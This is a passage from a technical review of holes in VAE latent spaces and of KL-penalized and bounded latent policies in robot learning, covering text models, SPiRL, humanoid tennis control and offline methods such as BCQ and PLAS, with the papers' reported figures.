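If the drawing falls into separate pieces, the data probably occupy separate regions of the latent space. A model of handwritten characters gave one connected piece, apart from some noise at the finest setting, while the text model gave many pieces at every setting. The comparison covers only one dataset of each kind. It also used a grouping distance of 0.1 for both, and latents that are more spread out look more fragmented at a fixed distance, so scale may explain some of the difference.

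Their fix also supports the explanation. They confined the average position of part of the latent to a triangle and added a training term that spread the data over it. Moving a review to a corner of the triangle then produced the intended sentiment in 60% of cases, with a BLEU score of 33.7. Without the added term, the success rate was 12%, so confining the latents helped only when training also filled the triangle.

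### Searching with the decoder

Li and colleagues looked for jumps instead. They trained five kinds of variational autoencoder on four text datasets, each with a 32-dimensional latent, and ran the following search 50 times for each of the 20 combinations:

1. Encode the training sentences and reduce the latents to their eight most important directions.
2. Draw a small cube around a few encoded sentences and pick a random point inside it.
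3. Walk through that point along each direction in tiny steps, decode every step and compute the jump score.
4. Mark a latent as a hole if its score is an outlier, more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.
5. Start new walks from the holes, and stop after finding 200.

Most runs took less than five minutes. In one run with three directions, the cube was about 0.1 wide in a space more than 5 wide, and the search still found over 200 holes along 85 lines. The holes formed clusters. They were also close to encoded training sentences, so a penalty or bound that keeps a latent near the data would not exclude them.

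The counts are weaker evidence of how common serious holes are. The threshold in step 4 is relative, and about 0.35% of values exceed it even in a normal distribution, so a search with enough tiny steps will find "holes" in almost any decoder. Step 5 also concentrates the search where it has already found jumps.

Text decoded from holes is mostly only a little worse than text decoded from just outside them. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives a text lower probability. It was higher inside holes than just outside them in all 20 combinations, but only by 1% to 15%. For a plain model of restaurant reviews, it was 428 inside, 386 just outside and 18,241 for an untrained decoder. One hole decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman", which is absurd but grammatical, while a neighbouring latent decoded to "a married couple is resting".

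Li and colleagues conclude that holes are not vacant, contrary to the hypothesis of Xu and colleagues. The two claims are compatible, because Xu and colleagues meant by "vacant" that few training items were encoded in a region, and a decoder can still produce grammatical text from such a region. Li and colleagues also searched right beside encoded sentences, where there may have been plenty of training data.

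Models with denser holes generated less fluent sentences from those holes. The absolute rank correlation between hole density and fluency was at least 0.70 on every dataset, but each correlation was calculated from only five models.

### Why training leaves regions empty

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, explain why a trained model can keep a large mismatch despite an objective that penalizes it. They split the objective's KL term into the two parts introduced earlier, the mutual information and the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. With N training items, the mutual information cannot exceed ln N, because a latent can at most identify which of the N items it came from. Good reconstruction raises the mutual information towards this limit, since the decoder works best when each item has its own latents. To remove the mismatch, the encoder then has to arrange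 thousands of narrow Gaussians so that together they look like one broad Gaussian. This is possible in principle but difficult to achieve with the networks and optimizers used.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both terms on 60,000 handwritten digits, for which the ceiling is 11.0 nats:

| Latent dimensions | Mutual information (nats) | Mismatch with the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
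| 10 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The direction of the KL divergence makes matters worse. Suppose the encoder leaves a region with prior probability h completely empty but matches the prior's shape everywhere else. The mismatch is then

$$-\ln(1-h)$$

For h = 5% this is 0.05 nats, and even for a hole covering half of the prior it is only 0.69. A text model's reconstruction term can run to hundreds of nats per item, so filling a hole barely improves the training objective. Encoding data where the prior has little density, however, incurs a large penalty. Training is therefore much better at keeping the data inside the prior than at filling the prior with data, and a policy held near the prior depends on the prior being filled.

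The same formula limits how large an empty region can be. With a mismatch of 0.21 nats, at most 19% of the prior can be empty, while with 8.35 nats the limit is more than 99.9%. The true empty share may be far smaller than these limits.

### Posterior collapse and the trade-off

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, found no hole problem in plain text models, which looks like a contradiction. The reason is posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the latent. A text decoder usually predicts each word from the words before it, and these are often enough without the latent. The encoder can then reduce its KL penalty to zero by giving every sentence the prior as its latent distribution.

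A collapsed model matches the prior perfectly and has no empty regions. But its latent has no effect on the output, so an optimizer gains nothing by searching the latent space.

The remedies for collapse bring the holes back. One multiplies the KL term by a weight below 1, and another uses a normalization step to keep the encoder's averages spread out. A third, from Zhang, Bai and colleagues, compares the prior with the combined latents of a group of sentences, one dimension at a time. In their results for questions and answers from Yahoo, a dimension is "active" if it carries information about the sentence and "consistent" if its aggregated posterior matches the prior. The mismatch column below is the average KL minus the mutual information.

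| Model | Average KL | Mutual information | Mismatch | Active dimensions | Consistent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Mild normalization | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 32 | 32 |
| KL weight 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 31 |
| KL weight 0.2 | 30.1 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 22 | 25 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 74.5 | 32 | 0 |
| Density-gap method, groups of 4 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 11 | 32 |
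| Density-gap method, default | 70.8 | 9.1 | 61.7 | 32 | 32 |

The mismatch of 61.7 nats suggests that the default method of Zhang, Bai and colleagues does not solve both problems, although they conclude that it does because all 32 dimensions are active and consistent. Each dimension can match the prior on its own while the dimensions together leave most of the space empty, just as points along a diagonal line can look normally distributed both horizontally and vertically. The default model also gave the data a lower likelihood than the plain model when its latents came from the prior (−358.0 against −330.7).

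Part of the 61.7-nat mismatch arises because the dataset is finite. The mutual information cannot exceed 9.2 nats for 10,000 test items, and the latents of all possible texts would fill more space than those of the test set. But the decoder also learned from a finite set. With 100,000 training items, the limit rises only to 11.5 nats, so a similar average KL would still leave a mismatch of about 59 nats.

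The trade-off is gradual, though. Mild normalization kept every dimension active with a mismatch of only 0.7 nats. 5.9 nats of information is enough to distinguish about 365 equally common kinds of text.

Xu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.35 and extra encoder training to prevent collapse, so they found empty regions in the type of model where one would expect them. Li and colleagues' search found 200 jumps in every run, including runs on a plain model of Yahoo text much like the one that collapsed for Zhang, Bai and colleagues. This is harder to explain if Li and colleagues' model had also collapsed. Either it had not, or the search's relative threshold was flagging trivial changes.

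### What a learned prior repairs

If the encoder can't match the prior, one option is to change the prior instead. The prior appears only in the mismatch term, so Hoffman and Johnson point out that setting it equal to the aggregated posterior would remove the mismatch without making reconstruction worse. But using that exact distribution is slow, because every evaluation requires the whole dataset, and it risks memorizing the training items. They suggest a flexible prior with several peaks instead.

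According to *CoVAE* (2025), a common way to deal with holes in the latent space is to train the autoencoder with a small KL weight and then fit a powerful generative model to its latents. This largely removes the holes, but it requires more training and more parameters and makes sampling slower. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) trains a flexible prior together with a fast sampler to avoid slow sampling.

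A learned prior addresses the second of the four conditions, that training data fill the region the prior covers. It improves random samples and is a more suitable reference for a KL penalty. It does not make the decoder smooth between neighbouring data points, and a prior with a continuous density may still put some probability between separate clusters of data. A learned prior also gives no protection if the designer still limits the policy with a simple box or a standard normal.

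### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The text models of 2019 to 2022 were small recurrent networks, and their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Holes remain a concern in newer designs. *Variational Autoencoding Discrete Diffusion with Enhanced Dimensional Correlations Modeling* (2025), which uses a standard normal prior, lists holes among its limitations.

Other recent text generators train an autoencoder and use a diffusion model as the learned prior. In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) compressed texts of 512 tokens (word pieces) into 16 vectors and recovered every token, but this did not make the latent space usable. When they blended the latents of two texts, perplexity rose between the endpoints, fastest for the model trained only to reconstruct.

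They also decoded generated latents into text, re-encoded it and measured how far the new latent was from the original. The mean squared difference was 0.721 for the reconstruction-only model. It fell to 0.499 after they trained the model to reproduce richer language features and to tolerate noise and missing values. The perplexity of generated stories fell from 71.5 to 30.2.

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin et al., 2026) repeated the blending test on 100 pairs of texts, with 101 points per pair. All four latent spaces gave their least fluent text in the middle of the blend. Training the encoder together with the diffusion model cut peak perplexity to about a third of that of an otherwise identical model.

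Blending tests are biased towards latents near the centre. In many dimensions, the midpoint of two independent draws from a standard normal is only about 71% as far from the centre as a typical draw, so some of the damage in these tests may come from using latents that the prior rarely produces. A policy restricted to a box can still choose such latents, but restricting it to a sphere of fixed radius rules them out.

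There is also evidence of robustness. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds noise to encoded texts and finds that reconstruction accuracy stays around 0.92 at a moderate noise level, then declines gradually as the noise increases. Because the noise was random, this is better evidence of robustness to accidental errors than to an optimizer.

Closeness to the latents of real texts also does not guarantee good output. In *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, Zhang (2026) generated latents that pointed in almost the same direction as those of real texts but decoded to repetitive or uncertain output. When rough drafts lost 3% of their tokens, the decoder's average probability for the correct tokens fell from 0.938 to 0.613 after a correction step. For systems that read latents as discrete codes, *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space*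 (2026) proves that standard training statistics do not reveal whether the encoder and decoder assign the same code to a latent. However, the average KL does limit how much their agreement can change between encoded data and draws from the prior.

### From sentences to robot actions

Jumps occur partly because words are discrete. A decoder that picks the most likely word must switch abruptly from one word to another somewhere, whereas an action decoder can pass smoothly through intermediate movements. Those movements are probably harmless if the recorded actions form one cluster. But if there are two clusters, a smooth path from one to the other crosses the gap between them, and a test for jumps would miss the crossing if it were gradual enough.

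Robots have the advantage of needing fewer latent dimensions than text models. The digit model with two latent dimensions had a mismatch of only 0.21 nats, and a designer can inspect such a small space directly. But an action decoder also receives the state, and there is much less data for each state. A text model has 100,000 sentences to fill a single latent space, whereas a robot may have one recorded action for a particular camera image. The encoder maps that action to one small patch of latents, and the decoder must generalise from similar states to cover the rest. The aggregated posterior can therefore match the prior over the whole dataset even when large regions of the latent space are empty for individual states.

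Posterior collapse also affects action decoders differently from text decoders. A collapsed text decoder can still write normal sentences, because it chooses each word based on the previous ones. A simple action decoder that outputs a single Gaussian doesn't condition on its earlier outputs. If some people had passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a decoder that ignored the latent would average their actions and steer into the obstacle. The large reconstruction error makes collapse less likely in such cases, but if it did happen, a latent space without holes would not prevent the collision.

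Unfamiliar situations create a further problem, because a latent can lie well inside a bound and still correspond to nothing in the training data. Glazunov and Zarras forced an encoder to place all its inputs in a bounded region and found that inputs unlike the training data tended to land in the holes between the latents of familiar inputs. An alarm based on this finding could stop a robot when the encoder gives an unusual latent.

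The encode-again test would be easy to run on a robot. It would decode the policy's latent into an action, encode that action in the same state and compare the two latents. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be weaker evidence that the action is in distribution, because encoding can recover the original latent even when the action falls in a gap in the training data.

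## Robot skills learned under a KL penalty

A robot arm trying random movements would almost never manage to open a microwave, move a kettle and switch on a burner. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, narrowed the search with recordings of other tasks. Their method, SPiRL, learns a latent space of short movements. It then trains a policy on the new task, with a KL penalty for choosing movements that are unlikely in the current state, given the recordings. The penalty is mainly meant to speed up exploration, but the rare-event bound also applies to this kind of limit.

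### A latent space of short movements

SPiRL calls a sequence of H consecutive actions a skill. It learns from recordings without rewards or task labels, using two models:

1. A variational autoencoder encodes each recorded sequence as a 10-dimensional latent and decodes the latent back into H actions.
2. A second network, the skill prior, reads the current state and outputs a Gaussian over latents. Training moves this Gaussian towards the latents of the sequences that followed similar states in the recordings.

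The autoencoder also has a standard normal prior, but its KL weight is only 0.01 for two of the test environments and 0.0005 for the third. Weights that small tend to leave holes, as they did in the text models, but SPiRL can tolerate them because the policy's penalty uses the skill prior instead.

The decoder doesn't receive the state as input, so it can produce a normal lifting movement when the gripper is empty. Only the skill prior and the policy match movements to situations. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a decoder that takes the state as input and found that it could make the new task harder to learn.

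On the new task, the policy π outputs a distribution over latents, and the robot carries out all H decoded actions before the policy chooses again. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,z_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z|s_t)\,\|\,p_a(z|s_t)\big)\right]$$

where r̃ is the reward collected during the skill, p_a is the skill prior and α is the penalty weight. The policy starts as a copy of the skill prior, and a squashing function keeps each latent dimension between −2 and 2. Unlike an offline agent, this policy practises in a simulator, so the critic can learn from the results of overrated actions.

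A single Gaussian can be a poor summary of the recorded skills, because the prior's training objective makes it cover every skill seen in a state, and a Gaussian can cover two separate groups only by also covering the space between them. Suppose that, along one latent dimension, the recorded skills form two equal groups centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. A policy with a standard deviation of 1 then has a KL divergence of 0.70 nats if it is centred on 0, where there are hardly any data, and 1.15 nats if it is centred on either group. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow a policy of that width to be centred on the gap but not on either group of real skills.

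Pertsch and colleagues tried priors with several peaks and found that a single Gaussian worked equally well in their experiments. Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022) disagree that this holds in general. In *Residual Skill Policies*, they report that the skills relevant to one state often lie far apart in latent space, so they use a normalizing flow as the skill prior.

### Tuning the weight to a target divergence

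Instead of choosing α directly, the designer chooses a target divergence δ. Pertsch and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to maximize reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below δ in every state. The weight then acts as an adjustable price:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha + \lambda\,(\mathrm{KL}-\delta)\big)$$

Here λ is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy is further from the prior than the target and falls while it is closer. (The paper's pseudocode prints the opposite sign, but the derivation in its appendix leads to this rule.)

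SPiRL uses one KL penalty weight for all states and adjusts it according to the average divergence over a batch. This rule is looser than the constraint it came from, because the policy can still diverge far from the prior in a few states if it stays close in the others.

Pertsch and colleagues tuned the target divergence, δ, separately for each environment, setting it to 1 nat for navigation and 5 nats for both manipulation tasks. A divergence of 5 nats per decision lets the policy always do something that the prior does only once in 148 decisions. They report no results for other targets, so their experiments don't show how the robot's movements change as the target gets smaller. Xu, Veloso and Song, whose later method *ASPiRe* combines several skill priors, name the target divergence as one of two settings that could affect learning.

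### The tasks and the ablations

All three tests took place in simulation, and each new task differed from the recorded ones.

| Environment | Recordings | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 routes through small random mazes | Reach a goal in a maze four times larger | Only SPiRL reached the goal |
| Block stacking | 37,000 scripted sequences with 5 blocks | Stack as many of 11 blocks as possible | 3.5 blocks on average, against 1.5 for the best rival |
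| Kitchen | 400 sequences controlled by a person | Four manipulations in an unseen order | All four completed in the run shown, against two for a prior over single actions |

Without the skill prior, a policy that searched the same latent space rarely stacked a block or moved a kitchen object, and did no better than a policy trained from scratch. In the maze, skills sampled uniformly from the latent space often led to collisions.

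The continuing KL penalty accounts for a good deal of SPiRL's success. When Pertsch and colleagues started the policy from the skill prior but replaced the penalty with the usual bonus for varied behaviour, the policy quickly drifted away from the prior and learned much more slowly. A policy that started at random but kept the penalty could still learn, provided that it began by drawing its skills from the prior.

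These results measure how well the policies found rewards. Pertsch and colleagues did not compare the decoded actions with recorded actions in similar states, so nobody knows how often the trained policies left the support of the data. Their test with poor recordings gives some indirect evidence that the policy depends on what the prior learned. The average number of blocks stacked fell from 3.5 to 2.0 when random movements made up half of the block-stacking data, and to 1.0 when they made up three quarters.

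### Divergence adds up over an episode

A limit of 1 nat sounds strict, but it applies to one decision, and a robot makes many. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the environment's responses. The responses follow the same physics whether the latents come from the policy or the prior, so they cancel when the two probabilities are divided. What remains is a sum:

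$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{episodes}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z|s_t)\,\|\,p_a(z|s_t)\big)\right]$$

An episode of 280 steps with 10-step skills has 28 decisions. If the KL divergence from the prior is 1 nat per decision, the total is 28 nats. That is enough for the policy to always produce an event that has probability e⁻²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³, under the prior. At the 5 nats per decision that SPiRL uses for manipulation, the total is 140 nats and the probability is about 10⁻⁶¹.

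Choices that each look ordinary can add up to unusual behaviour. Suppose each skill drawn from the prior moves the gripper left or right by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After 28 skills, the gripper will typically be about 5 cm from where it started. A policy that shifts every movement 1.4 cm to the left has a divergence from the prior of 1 nat per decision and ends up 40 cm to the left. Movements of 1.4 cm are common under the prior, but a run of 28 in the same direction is rare and could take the arm to a part of the table it never visited in the recordings.

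A state-dependent prior can resist such drift if the recordings show the arm turning back near the edge, but only in states the recordings cover.

Solving a new task also requires a large total divergence. The kitchen has seven objects the arm can manipulate. If the prior picked four different ones at random, it would choose a particular four in a particular order once in 840 episodes. Always choosing them would therefore need 6.7 nats, before counting the precision each manipulation requires. A cap of 5 nats on the whole episode, like the caps Cohen and colleagues placed on whole conversations, would prevent the agent from doing this reliably. But SPiRL's setting would allow 140 nats, about 20 times what the choice of objects and order needs. The KL divergence does not measure whether an unusual sequence solves the task or breaks something.

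With longer skills, an agent makes fewer decisions. Rana and colleagues used 10-step skills in episodes of 50 to 100 steps, so each episode had only 5 to 10 decisions. But Pertsch and colleagues found that very long skills slow learning, because the latent space has to represent many more possible movements.

### When the state is unfamiliar

A skill prior is trained only on states in the recordings. In other states, its mean and width are extrapolations, and so is the output of any decoder that takes the state as input. The maze experiment partly avoids this problem because the agent observes only its immediate surroundings, so a corridor in the larger maze can look much like one in a small maze.

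In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied how learned priors behave away from their training data. They trained Gaussian policies on demonstrations and found that the predicted variance shrank towards zero in unfamiliar states, where it should have grown.

This matters because of how KL divergence depends on the prior's width. If the policy and the prior both have standard deviation σ and their means are a distance d apart, the divergence is

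$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With d = 1, this is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 and 50 nats for σ = 0.1. An overconfident prior therefore makes the penalty pull the policy strongly towards an action that is only a guess.

Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of a reference policy's predicted uncertainty, using a simulated hand that had to open a door. Their reference policies had the same average actions, which solved the task about 80% of the time, and differed only in predicted uncertainty. With uncertainty estimates from ordinary neural networks, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later deteriorated. With a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, success approached 100%. Neither combining several networks nor setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 solved the problem.

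A wider prior improves learning, but it does not keep the robot's behaviour in distribution. The penalty is weak where the Gaussian process is uncertain, so the policy can explore there, which is useful in a simulator but possibly dangerous on a real robot. In an unfamiliar state, the policy can take almost any action and still have low divergence from a wide prior. If the prior is narrow in that state, low divergence means that the policy is copying a guess.

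Rudner and colleagues studied priors over actions and did not test latent priors. SPiRL's skill prior is a similar neural network with a Gaussian output, so its width could collapse in the same way.

*Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2022) tests priors over latents on new tasks. Its agents learned either to travel along corridors or to stack blocks, and then faced new sequences. All the priors learned from the same policy but received different amounts of information.

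| What the prior reads | KL on old corridor tasks | KL on old block tasks | Score on two new corridors (maximum 1) | Score on four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2.05 |
| Current and previous step | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 3.13 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Learned selection from last 20 steps | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 3.36 |

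The prior that received all of the last 20 steps as input matched the old policy best but was a poor guide to the new tasks. Salter and colleagues explain this with a theorem that the more inputs a network receives, the more those inputs can differ between training and later use. But a prior that receives too few inputs cannot distinguish situations that call for different skills. A designer therefore cannot judge a skill prior only by how well it fits the recordings.

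The two-corridor task had a solution entirely within the training data, so Salter and colleagues expected that starting from a pretrained policy would restore the lost performance, but it restored only part. They attribute this to the critic, which learned from the new task alone and soon encouraged out-of-distribution behaviour despite the KL penalty. They did not report measuring how far the behaviour moved from the data.

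In the same study, penalizing latents worked about as well as penalizing the resulting actions. Agents with a two-level prior scored 0.80 on the two-corridor task with a latent penalty and 0.75 with an action penalty. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the latent divergence is an upper bound on the action divergence only when the policy and prior share a decoder. If training also changes the decoder, that adds divergence that a latent penalty does not measure.

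### When the recordings lack the right movement

Rana and colleagues took skills from scripted controllers that pushed and grasped a block on an empty table. They then changed the task by lowering the table's friction, adding a tray with raised edges, or requiring the robot to stack a block on a larger one or use a hook. On two of these tasks, SPiRL learned faster than methods based on single actions, but its final performance stayed low. It could recombine the old movements but not adjust them.

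Their own method adds a small correction to every decoded action:

$$a = a' + \delta a$$

Here a′ comes from the decoder and δa from a second policy, which learns during the new task and takes the state, the latent and a′ as input. Adding the correction δa improved final performance by allowing actions that the decoder would not produce. In the stacking task, the original controllers could not raise the gripper above the larger block, so no policy limited to their movements could have succeeded. The correction also means that a designer cannot confine the robot's actions by limiting the latent alone.

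A plot of Rana and colleagues' latent space shows samples from the standard normal prior landing where there are no encoded skills. The plot reduces four dimensions to two, which can distort distances, but a behavioural test supports the same conclusion. During early exploration, the arm interacted with an object in 45.4% of steps when guided by their state-dependent prior, compared with 9.4% when using random skills from the latent space. Most random skills were irrelevant to the current state, which is a less serious fault than incoherent movement but hinders learning just as much.

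Rana and colleagues' prior is a flow, which can in principle produce every latent, but they acknowledge that it gives very little probability to useful skills that are absent from the recordings. A strong penalty for leaving such a prior would discourage those skills even when a different task needs them.

### Humanoid controllers

A humanoid robot has dozens of joints, and a policy that controls each joint separately can learn to complete its task with movements no person would make. Researchers therefore train a decoder on human motion and have the task policy choose the decoder's latent inputs. *ASE* (2022) did this for simulated characters by training against a network that learns to tell generated motion from recorded motion. PULSE instead trains a controller to imitate recorded motion, then compresses that controller into an encoder, a decoder and a learned prior. *Emergent Active Perception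 and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of PULSE for humanoids that see and handle objects.

The clearest report of a task policy exploiting such a latent space is *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026). Zhang, Lu and colleagues recorded five hours of strokes and footwork from five amateur players, learned a latent space from these fragments, and trained a policy to choose latents that would return the ball. Without a further limit, the policy succeeded with jittery movements, such as switching back and forth between running styles on the way to the ball, even though the reward already penalised high torque and rough joint movement.

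Their remedy is a barrier around the state-dependent prior. If μ and σ are the prior's mean and standard deviation in the current state, the decoder receives

$$z = \mu + \lambda\sigma\tanh(u)$$

where u is the policy's output and λ sets the width of the barrier. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, each latent dimension stays within λ standard deviations of the mean. The permitted range is narrow where the prior is certain and wide where it is not. As with a box, the policy can still concentrate on any latent inside the barrier.

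| Shot type or court area | Success without barrier | Success with barrier | Joint acceleration without | Joint acceleration with | Torque without | Torque with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 93.1% | 96.5% | 37.6 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Backhand | 77.0% | 82.1% | 31.8 | 27.8 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Forecourt | 84.7% | 86.4% | 30.6 | 25.5 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| Backcourt | 87.4% | 89.8% | 32.1 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 7.6 |

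On average over 10,000 simulated trials, the barrier cut torque by 32% to 44%, while the success rate rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Success rates alone therefore show little of the difference between the two policies.

Acceleration and torque are indirect measures of naturalness, because a very smooth movement can be unlike anything a person does. The comparison also gives no values for the players' recorded motion, so it is unclear how close either policy came to it. The jitter shows why checking single actions is not enough, since each running style may be in the recordings even if rapid switching between them is not.

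The controller chooses a latent 50 times per second. A training episode with eight balls launched 2 seconds apart lasts about 16 seconds, so the controller makes roughly 800 decisions. Even if the KL penalty kept divergence from the prior to 0.035 nats per decision, the total would be 28 nats over the episode.

In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues' adaptations of ASE and PULSE returned 63% and 72% of forehands, with higher joint acceleration and torque than the system with the barrier. The PULSE version had no way to correct the racket wrist, whose recorded movements were inaccurate, so its lower success rate can't be attributed to its prior alone. Removing the wrist correction from Zhang and colleagues' own system reduced its forehand success to 82%.

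Other recent controllers put the latents on a sphere. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) does so to avoid unbounded regions of low density, where randomly chosen latents produce unstable motion. *AnyBody* (2026) also uses a unit sphere and adds a training penalty for abrupt changes between consecutive latents, the kind of switching that the tennis policy exploited. A fixed sphere controls the latent's length, but it is the same in every state, so it can't indicate whether a crouch or a sidestep suits the current situation, as a state-dependent prior can.

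*BFM-Zero* (2025) tested latents halfway between those of two skills, measured along the surface of a sphere, on simulated and real humanoids. The robots performed meaningful intermediate movements without further training, so the decoder can behave well at some points between familiar skills. However, midpoints chosen by a researcher are an easier test than latents chosen by a policy trained to maximize reward.

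## Offline policies confined to a bounded latent range

Unlike SPiRL's robot arm and the tennis-playing humanoid, an offline policy cannot train in a simulator, so it relies more on the limit placed on its latent.

Most of the work on this design between 2020 and 2024 used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The recurring robots are the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. "Random" datasets come from untrained policies and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" datasets hold everything a medium policy experienced while learning, and "medium-expert" ones combine medium and expert recordings. The historical scores below show how these methods responded to changes in the latent limit, not what offline learning can achieve now.

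### Sampling candidates or choosing the latent

In Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the agent draws 10 latents in each state, decodes them into candidate actions, adjusts each candidate slightly and takes the one with the highest value under the critic. The method is close to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments.

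The theory behind BCQ covers a simpler setting, an environment with finitely many states and actions and no randomness. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that extrapolation error disappears in this setting if the policy takes only actions recorded in the state it is in. The best such policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. The proof no longer applies with continuous actions, where a decoder replaces the list of recorded actions. Small changes to BCQ's settings sometimes made its value estimates unstable on one HalfCheetah task, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the decoder had produced out-of-distribution actions.

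Sampling does give some protection against a bad decoder. If a random latent decodes to a certain kind of action with probability p, at least one of 10 candidates will be of that kind with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which never exceeds 10p. For a gap like the one in the two-cluster test, where p was 0.0038, this is 3.7%. Before any adjustment, the agent can therefore enter the gap in at most 3.7% of its decisions, however much the critic overrates it. Picking the best of 10 draws costs at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence, and a policy free to spend 1.4 nats in any way could enter the gap 37% of the time.

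Zhou and colleagues gave up this protection in exchange for more freedom. They object that sampling ties the policy to how common each action is in the data, which makes rare good actions hard to use. Their method, PLAS, works as follows:

1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded states and actions, then freeze it.
2. For each recorded state, have the policy output one number per latent dimension, squash it with tanh and multiply by 2, so that it lies between −2 and 2.
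3. Decode this latent, together with the state, into an action.
4. Train two critics on the recorded rewards, using decoded actions for the next state in the training target.
5. Adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's value for the decoded action, by passing the gradient back through the frozen decoder.

If the single latent that the policy chooses for a state decodes to an action in a gap in the data, the robot takes that action every time it is in that state.

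Zhou and colleagues had good reason to avoid penalties on the actions themselves. They simulated a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and a learned policy with a standard deviation of 0.5. They measured the distance between the two with maximum mean discrepancy, which an earlier offline method, BEAR, used as a constraint. At one common setting, the distance was smallest when the learned policy was centred on 0, where the behaviour policy never acts. A latent policy doesn't have this particular problem, because most of the latent space decodes to one cluster of actions or the other.

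### A robot sliding along a cloth

Zhou and colleagues also tested PLAS on a physical robot arm. They clamped one corner of a cloth to a stand, and the gripper had to slide along the edge towards the far corner without losing hold. A touch sensor on one finger detected the cloth. At each step the policy chose only a horizontal and a vertical movement, and a fixed procedure adjusted the grip. The robot earned reward for horizontal movement, and the episode ended when the cloth slipped out.

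The training data were about 7,000 steps left over from an earlier learning run, most of them poor, plus five expert demonstrations totalling around 300 steps. Behaviour cloning failed because it copied the poor steps too. BCQ performed about the same as cloning, and a standard algorithm with no constraint did worse. BEAR did reasonably well early in training and then deteriorated. PLAS ended close to the expert's performance in evaluations of five episodes each.

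This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, on data of mixed quality. It is weaker evidence about the latent limit, because there are few ways to produce a strange action with only two action dimensions, and because only reward was measured.

### Errors in the critic

Zhou and colleagues also tested more directly for the critic errors that make unsupported actions dangerous. For 50 episodes, they ran policies trained on the Walker2d medium-expert data and compared the critic's value for each action with the reward that followed. BEAR's critic greatly overestimated the reward, and the critic of another method, BRAC, greatly underestimated it. PLAS's critic had a low squared error throughout training and no strong bias in either direction.

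A critic should greatly overestimate the value of a policy that exploits its mistakes, so the absence of large overestimates suggests that this policy was not exploiting them. However, an accurate value estimate does not prove that an action was in the data, since a critic can also extrapolate correctly. The test covered only one dataset.

### What it costs to leave the support

The optional layer in PLAS shifts each decoded action by up to ε in every dimension, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues tried several values of ε:

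| Dataset | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 32.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 44.6 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Hopper, random | 10.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 3.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 25.8 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 28.3 |

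On the Hopper medium data, a shift of up to 0.2 reduced a mediocre policy's score to almost nothing. BCQ has a similar layer, and Fujimoto and colleagues found that larger shifts with expert data also lowered the reward and made the value estimates less stable. HalfCheetah's scores barely changed, possibly because it can't fail by falling over as the Hopper can.

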